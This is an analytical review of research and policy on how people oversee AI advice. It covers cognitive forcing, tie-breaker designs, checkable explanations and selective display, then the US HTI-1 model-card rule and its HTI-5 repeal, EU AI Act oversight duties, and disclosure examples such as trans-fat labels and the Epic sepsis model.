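*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing designs with AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

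| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions by 16 points but barely changed overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72 percent of the time without forcing and 67 percent with it. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. By these figures, d', a measure of how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones, was roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it. This suggests that people became slightly better at judging the advice as well as warier of it. Even with forcing, people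 did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the forcing designs made only people who enjoy effortful thinking significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than a delay.

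Later work has found a similar trade-off. Bo and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* applies the idea to writing with AI and warns that too much friction can hurt performance.

Answering first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment with visual puzzles, people who were least confident in their first answer switched to the AI's conflicting answer about 82 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the most confident. Most first answers to these puzzles were wrong, so confidence was not a good reason to keep one.

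### Independent judgments with a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose hiding the AI's answer from the person who judges the case. If the person's answer matches the AI's, it stands. If not, a second person decides. The researchers tested this design by recombining recorded decisions from their ten datasets. In every dataset, the design was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, and the average gain was about 4.5 percentage points.

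This procedure is more accurate overall but catches fewer of the AI's errors. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 percent of disputes where it was right and 53 percent where it was wrong. People who saw the advice themselves adopted it in 34 percent and 20 percent of such cases, respectively. Tie-breakers were hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d' was about 0.5, compared with 0.4). They agreed with the AI more often, which raised overall accuracy because the AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice.

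It also needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and that person has to be reasonably good at the task, because people did worse with a poor tie-breaker than with AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior staff, who would see only the disputed cases. The results come from recombined records, so they can't show how a clinic would work under this system.

### Making answers easier to check

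People may accept a wrong answer because checking it seems like too much trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain. In a simple version of this account, checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

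If the AI is wrong one time in five, a reliable check is worth an average of 10 cents when catching an error earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when catching one earns 1 cent.

The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of a maze's four exits was correct. A simulated AI suggested exits, and its accuracy was usually 80 percent. Some people also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever its exit was wrong.

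- **Harder mazes:** Highlighting the route reduced acceptance of wrong exits in the largest mazes. It made no detectable difference in small or medium ones, perhaps because solving those took less effort.
- **Written directions:** A list of moves such as "left, up, right" worked no better than the AI's answer alone, since people had to trace each step themselves.
- **Obvious errors:** When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.
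- **Higher rewards:** People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

In the largest mazes, highlighted routes also improved overall accuracy, so they did more than make people suspicious. But the researchers ensured that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. A chatbot's argument for a wrong answer may be easy to read yet contain no fault that a non-expert can spot.

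The task also affects what makes an answer easy to check. Cohen and colleagues suggest two reasons why a language model's explanations were the best aid for logic questions, while a probability for each option seemed to work slightly better for visual puzzles. Readers can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but they have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also more informative for the puzzles, where the model often spread them across several options, than for the logic questions, where it often gave a wrong answer a very high probability.

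These reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate them. The explanations for the puzzles came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a program trained on such puzzles, so the two groups saw different mistakes. The groups were also small and included only students in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The results are a good reason to test an aid on the task it is meant for, but they are not enough to choose one in advance.

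Other designs help people decide what to check. Notes about an AI's specific weaknesses can point to the kinds of cases where it often fails, and two-sided explanations can include reasons against a particular answer. Natural frequencies make it clearer how many alarms are false, but they don't identify which ones.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If people could reliably tell right advice from wrong, a person with an AI should outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether this happens by combining results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

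On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = -0.23). The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = -0.54).

In one of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks, which used bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, which used fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

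The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments on generative AI and adds them to a running analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of October 2026, from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (-0.35). The second figure isn't clearly worse than in 2024, because the margins of error overlap. It also comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments tested the AI alone.

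People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the work. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though perhaps only because they led people to accept more answers from an AI that was better than they were. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain the results. The agents may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

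### Practice with feedback

These averages may be low partly because participants rarely get a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had a condition in which participants were told the correct answer after each case.

Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.31). When they got both, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.30), although this estimate comes from only 24 results and is compatible with no benefit. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the difference could have another cause.

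Li and Steyvers' experiment with coloured dots is better evidence that feedback can teach people to spot errors, though the task was unusually simple. Gor and colleagues' trivia tournament was closer to ordinary use, because players had a match to win. As the matches went on, the share of wrong answers on the questions that teams discussed fell from 28 to 18 percent. The tournament had no comparison group without practice, and the topics varied, so learning may not explain the whole improvement.

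Players also learned when to stop an AI from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. But 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than the best moment, often after the AI had lost points for the team.

Where feedback is slow or missing, a hospital or lender could let staff practise on old cases with known outcomes, but this would help only if the AI made similar mistakes on new ones.

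### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Selective display shows people the AI's advice only when they are likely to benefit from it, so they can't accept wrong advice in the other cases. Suppose a doctor is right on 90 percent of the cases she feels sure about and 60 percent of the others, while the AI is right on 75 percent of both. A simple system would show her the AI's advice only when she is unsure.

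*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes a more elaborate version. The person answers first. The software then uses the person's confidence and the AI's to estimate how likely the person is to accept advice that contradicts their answer. It shows the advice only if it predicts, based on this estimate, that the advice would improve the decision. Otherwise, the person's answer stands.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) found in a large experiment that selective advice improved decisions significantly more than constant advice. People also responded more positively to the selective advice.

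A related approach lets software decide some cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened in their puzzle experiment if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the second, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. The gain would have come from keeping more of the AI's right answers (95 percent, compared with 76 percent for participants), as the program would have corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors (31 percent, compared with 37.5). The researchers made this calculation after the experiment, so the rule needs a test with new participants.

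Selective display shifts the work of judging advice from the person to the software, which needs good information about both the person and the AI. Some of the advice it withholds will be right. People may also assume that the AI agrees with them when they see no advice, much as they can assume that a picture without a label is real.

### When the AI is usually right

In the experiments by Buçinca, Vasconcelos, Bo, Cohen and their colleagues, the AI was usually wrong on at least a fifth of the questions. Catching errors becomes much harder when they are rare. If an AI is wrong once in 100 cases and a person earns 50 cents for each error caught, a reliable check earns them only half a cent on average. It may then be reasonable to stop checking, at least if the stakes are low.

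Attention is also likely to decline. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites monitoring research in which people miss more signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that working with AI can go wrong when people become less vigilant after many accurate outputs, or when they step in needlessly although the AI is already better at the task.

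The harm from needless overrides can be large. Suppose a person is right on 70 percent of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. The table shows how often the person and the AI would each be right when they disagree.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements where the AI is right | Disagreements where the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 225 | 175 |
| 95% | 285 | 35 |
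| 99% | 297 | 7 |

With the most accurate AI, someone who overruled it at every disagreement would correct 7 errors and introduce 297.

Designs that make people more cautious become less useful as the AI becomes more accurate. In the carbohydrate experiment, cognitive forcing raised people's accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, overall accuracy would fall by about 4 points. With an AI that was right 99 percent of the time, forcing would be worthwhile only if missing an error were at least 26 times as bad as rejecting a right answer. Missing a melanoma could be that much worse than making an unnecessary appointment, but the difference is probably smaller for film recommendations.

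Designs for a highly accurate AI should direct people's attention to the few outputs most likely to be wrong. Confidence scores can help, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the scores can't reveal errors to which the model assigns high confidence. To find those errors, people need other evidence, such as a source they can check or a fact the AI didn't have.

### The designs compared

Few of these designs have faced a realistic test outside an experiment.

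| Design | What it improves | What it costs | Strength of evidence | Tested outside the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | People accept fewer wrong answers | Time, effort and some right answers | Moderate for reducing overreliance, weak for overall accuracy | Medicine uses checklists and pauses, but mostly without AI |
| Independent judgments with a tie-breaker | Overall accuracy, but not error-catching | A second person in 22 to 49% of cases | Good across ten datasets, but simulated | No, though some of the decisions came from doctors |
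| Explanations that are easy to check | People accept fewer wrong answers on hard tasks | Works only if errors leave a visible fault | Good for mazes, less certain elsewhere | Partly, in factory inspection |
| Language model's explanation of a logic question | People use more right answers and correct more wrong ones | Reading time, and no clear benefit on visual puzzles | Weak, with 20 people per group | No |
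| Arguments for and against an answer | Possibly discrimination | More to read, and objections may be generic | Weak, with 25 people per group | No |
| Notes on specific weaknesses | People know which cases to check | Someone has to find the weaknesses first | Mixed, and depends on people's own skill | No |
| Natural frequencies | People understand better what an alarm means | Needs figures for the right population | Good for understanding, but not a test of error-catching | Not with AI |
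| Practice with feedback | Discrimination | Needs prompt, reliable outcomes | Strong in one simple task, otherwise correlational | Partly, in a trivia tournament |
| Selective display | Accuracy compared with constant advice | Hides some right advice and needs data on the user | Promising, from one large experiment | No |
| Reminder to verify | Discrimination on logic questions | Very little, though people may learn to ignore it | Weak, with no such benefit on estimates | Partly, in a classroom |
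| Highlighted uncertain words | People accept less wrong advice, but possibly less right advice too | Time and lower user ratings | Moderate evidence of little or no gain in discrimination | No |

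## Oversight by officials, committees and other intermediaries

In most experiments on interface design, people who doubted the AI could simply choose another answer. At work, being right about an error is often not enough. A transparency artifact might help a nurse correctly suspect that a sepsis alert is false, but it can't give her the time she needs to examine the patient before the next alarm, the authority to depart from the alert, or a practical way to do so. It also can't make anyone accountable for fixing or removing the software if false alerts continue.

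*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyses interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians in the Netherlands and eight AI experts. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, but they reported limited legal and organisational support for responding when an AI system was uncertain or wrong. They wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they suggest one reason why clinicians may not read model cards written by experts.

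### Who has to understand the artifact

One response is to write better model cards for clinicians. Another is to accept that most clinicians will never read one and write instead for people who act on their behalf, such as a hospital's purchasing committee, a regulator or a journalist.

Having a committee review a model card takes less staff time than having every clinician read it. If a hospital has 600 clinicians and the card takes 15 minutes to read, they would spend 150 hours in total. Five committee members could each spend four hours on it, for a total of 20 hours, and one of them could be a statistician.

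Some faults are also invisible to anyone who sees one case at a time. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 percent of men and 50 percent of equally qualified women. An auditor would need the records of nearly 400 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test. A recruiter who reads ten files a week has almost no chance of noticing it, however well she understands the tool's documentation.

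In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The researchers needed many patients' records to detect this error, which a doctor couldn't have seen from one patient's score.

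A committee that decides whether to buy a tool can't tell whether a later alert about a particular patient is wrong. It may also care about things the patient doesn't, such as saving staff time. Some people have nobody acting for them, such as a loan applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payment. Even if the bank's purchasing committee is well informed, she still needs information about her own case.

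### The American rule on health software

A recent dispute in the United States centred on who reads these documents. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification programme for software that holds patient records. The programme is voluntary, but according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified software supports the care delivered by more than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians.

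ONC's HTI-1 rule added a form of model card to the programme. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool with certified software, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission score, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These included who built and paid for the tool, what it should and should not be used for, its training data, whether it used demographic data, and how well it performed. According to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the aim was to let users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe.

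The information had to be in plain language, but it didn't have to be on the main screen. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists three permitted ways to show it: direct display, a "drill down" through menus, or a link out of the software. A developer could therefore comply by putting the information on a page that few clinicians would come across during a shift.

ONC released a new rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. From 28 December, it removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), gives its general aims as reducing the burden on developers, offering flexibility and supporting innovation. HHS expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).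 The rule also cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so that figure isn't the cost of the cards alone.

Part of the justification was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a commentary on the final rule. ONC had set out its evidence in the proposed rule (Federal Register, December 2025). It wrote that developers had told it most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes, citing a letter from the EHR Association, which represents health record software companies. It added that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had accessed, recorded or modified an attribute.

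When ONC introduced the cards, it estimated that they would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, saving up to $3 billion over ten years on sepsis alone. It now wrote that it had found no research showing this improvement. Its other reasons had little to do with readers. Developers complained that companies outside the programme didn't face the same duties, and a presidential order from January 2025 called for agencies to review AI rules that might hold back American companies.

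According to Nonalgorithmic, most of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the card's real readers had always been hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, not clinicians on a ward. These teams could ask for the card before a tool went live and later use it to compare the tool's performance with the developer's promises.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar case in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). In August 2022, his office began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many said that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they generally had little insight into how it worked. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta argued that ONC should revise the cards if providers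 found them hard to use.

### What each side's evidence shows

| Claim | Evidence offered | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards | Reports from software developers | Plausible, but the developers had to pay for the cards and ONC cited no usage figures |
| Nobody has used the cards | No public record of use after about a year | Very little, since ONC cited no attempt to collect such records |
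| The cards haven't improved care | No published research | Little either way, because studies of care take time |
| Hospitals need the information | California's inquiry, begun in 2022 | Hospitals depended on vendors' word, but the inquiry began before the cards existed |
| Healthcare organisations want transparency | About 90 percent of over 150 respondents from the Coalition for Health AI rated it important | Demand among interested organisations, not use |
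| Committees are the real readers | Public comments | A sensible division of labour, but no count of decisions that a card changed |

ONC's claim that there is no evidence of use is probably right about clinicians. It fits the interviews in the Netherlands and the workshop where healthcare workers understood about two-thirds of the documentation for a sepsis model. The claim also covers administrators, but it is much weaker there because a committee could download a card, discuss it in a meeting and reject a tool without leaving any public trace. The developers and hospitals are the ones likely to have logs showing how often users opened the cards.

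The commenters haven't shown that committees caught any problems, either. They would need examples of tools that a hospital rejected, restricted or tested further because of what a card contained. Minutes and purchasing records could settle much of this dispute, and hospitals could still collect them for the period when the duty was in force.

Even if no clinician ever opened a card, that would justify removing the cards from the software, but not necessarily abolishing them. ONC could have kept a duty to give them to hospitals that asked. Low readership also doesn't justify removing the separate duty to manage risks, because managing risks would protect patients whether or not anyone read about it. To justify removing that duty, ONC has to rely on its arguments about cost, innovation and unequal treatment.

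Healthcare providers could use the cards to help meet a legal duty without judging a model's quality. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics. The cards' source attributes had to include any use of specific demographic data, so a compliance officer could read that entry, know what to check next and show that she had checked. Bonta argued that losing the cards would make this duty much harder to meet. This is the clearest example in the dispute of a reader with a definite decision to make.

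Hospitals can now ask for the same information in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The Coalition for Health AI had already introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. Large health systems may be able to insist on model cards, but a small rural hospital probably has less bargaining power and fewer people who could interpret them.

Even well-resourced committees may need help. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that health organisations had asked HHS for support in governing and evaluating AI tools. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October provider groups urged the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hold developers responsible for medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped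 to evaluate them. Hospitals can reasonably want both the information and someone else to bear the responsibility. But if only the maker can evaluate a device, a card from the maker gives the hospital little means of checking it.

### People assigned to check algorithms

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its outputs. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some stressed the official's discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found evidence suggesting that people were mostly unable to do the checking these policies expected. He also found that the policies made it easier to justify a faulty algorithm, because an agency could point to the person in charge of checking it.

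He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification. This would move much of the work of oversight from the official using the algorithm to an institution, which is also what the commenters on the American rule wanted.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI in an experiment with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated by gender or was programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, though participants' own biases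 still affected them.

This result fits the example of the hiring tool, because a biased recommendation about one applicant can look entirely reasonable. Lack of guidance may also have contributed. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Overseers do better when they have other information and the error is visible in the individual case. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff saw a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.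 They also had the caller's account and other records, which probably helped. Because the errors occurred in a real workplace, the study is good evidence that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well.

Newer field evidence comes from Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, which is piloting AI that helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports figures for Texas from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved 58 percent of the requests that it hadn't (22 of every 38).

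Those clinicians used their authority to disagree with the AI. But the figures don't show whether their decisions were right, or how many of the remaining refusals were wrong. The AI may also have been passing uncertain cases to a person, in which case many of the reversals were part of the intended process. Above the level of individual cases, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the pilot, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The public learned of this only because an outside group sued for the records.

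Overseers may also lose the skills they need. In a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. Still, a hospital that counts on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes should check from time to time how well they do without it.

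### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act has separate articles on information (Article 13) and oversight (Article 14) for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. They mostly bind the provider that develops a system, although they are often described as duties of deployers, the organisations that use it.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and human oversight measures. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

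Article 26 contains the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. This covers most of what the nurse with the false alert would need. The article doesn't mention time, but a regulator could count enough time per case as support.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states' negotiators agreed in 2026 to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. We therefore have little evidence of how they work in practice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that a deployer could give an overseer authority and an override button and still fail to prevent discrimination, unless someone also examines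 the pattern across many decisions.

### Disclosure that works on suppliers

A disclosure can help people who never read it if it leads suppliers to improve their products. Suppose a biscuit maker sells 10 million packets a year at a profit of 20 cents each. A new label shows that the biscuits contain an unhealthy fat, and 2 percent of customers read it and switch to another brand. The company loses 200,000 sales a year and $40,000 in profit. If a healthier oil would cost it $30,000 a year, changing the recipe is more profitable, and customers who never read the label get healthier biscuits too.

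Something similar happened with trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. American food labels had to list them from January 2006, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. A 2019 analysis by Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined results from several countries and found that labelling was associated with 64 percent less artificial trans fat in products and 9 percent less salt. City bans and bad publicity also put pressure on manufacturers, so the changes can't all be attributed to labelling. Manufacturers also adapted to the labelling rules. American labels could show zero for anything under half a gram per serving, so a product could contain some trans fat and appear to have none.

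Restaurant hygiene grades are a more disputed example. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the grade cards that Los Angeles County had introduced in 1998. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, restaurants' revenue began to depend more on their hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent. Restaurants had a reason to clean their kitchens even if diners didn't know how inspectors calculated the grades.

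The claim that the grades reduced illness didn't hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data in 2019. California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They found the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. This also makes the higher inspection scores harder to interpret. Kitchens may have become cleaner, but inspectors may also have become more generous once their marks determined the letter in the window.

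### What AI disclosure would need for the same effect

An AI developer will improve its product in response to a disclosure if it expects to lose more from a bad result than the improvement would cost. Hospitals are in one way better placed than shoppers to create that pressure, because a single large hospital group can account for a noticeable share of a developer's sales. But many predictive tools come as part of the software that hospitals use for patient records. A hospital that dislikes its sepsis alert may have to switch it off, pay for another one or replace the whole record system, and replacing the system is so expensive that a threat to do so isn't credible.

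Buyers also need figures they can compare, and model cards, unlike food labels, don't provide them. Two developers can both report accurate results for their sepsis alerts after testing them on different patients and with different definitions of sepsis. Hospitals could learn from the 31 attributes what each developer had done, but disclosing those attributes didn't require developers to run a common test.

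Independent testing can put pressure on a developer even when no model card is required. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, one of the largest makers of medical record software, on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of the stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis. It also ranked patients by risk much less accurately than Epic's documentation reported. Epic overhauled the model the following year. If the new model was better, most nurses who had received the alerts could benefit from the change without reading the study.

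The Michigan researchers had the hospital's own records, the expertise to analyse them and the freedom to publish the results. A disclosure rule could give hospitals without a research department similar evidence by funding an independent body to run the same test at several sites. The people writing the rule would also have to choose the published figures carefully, because developers will improve whatever buyers compare. If the label showed only the share of sepsis cases that a tool catches, a developer could raise it by making the tool issue more alerts. The label would need to show false alarms as well, or nurses would end up with more alerts to check and less time for each.
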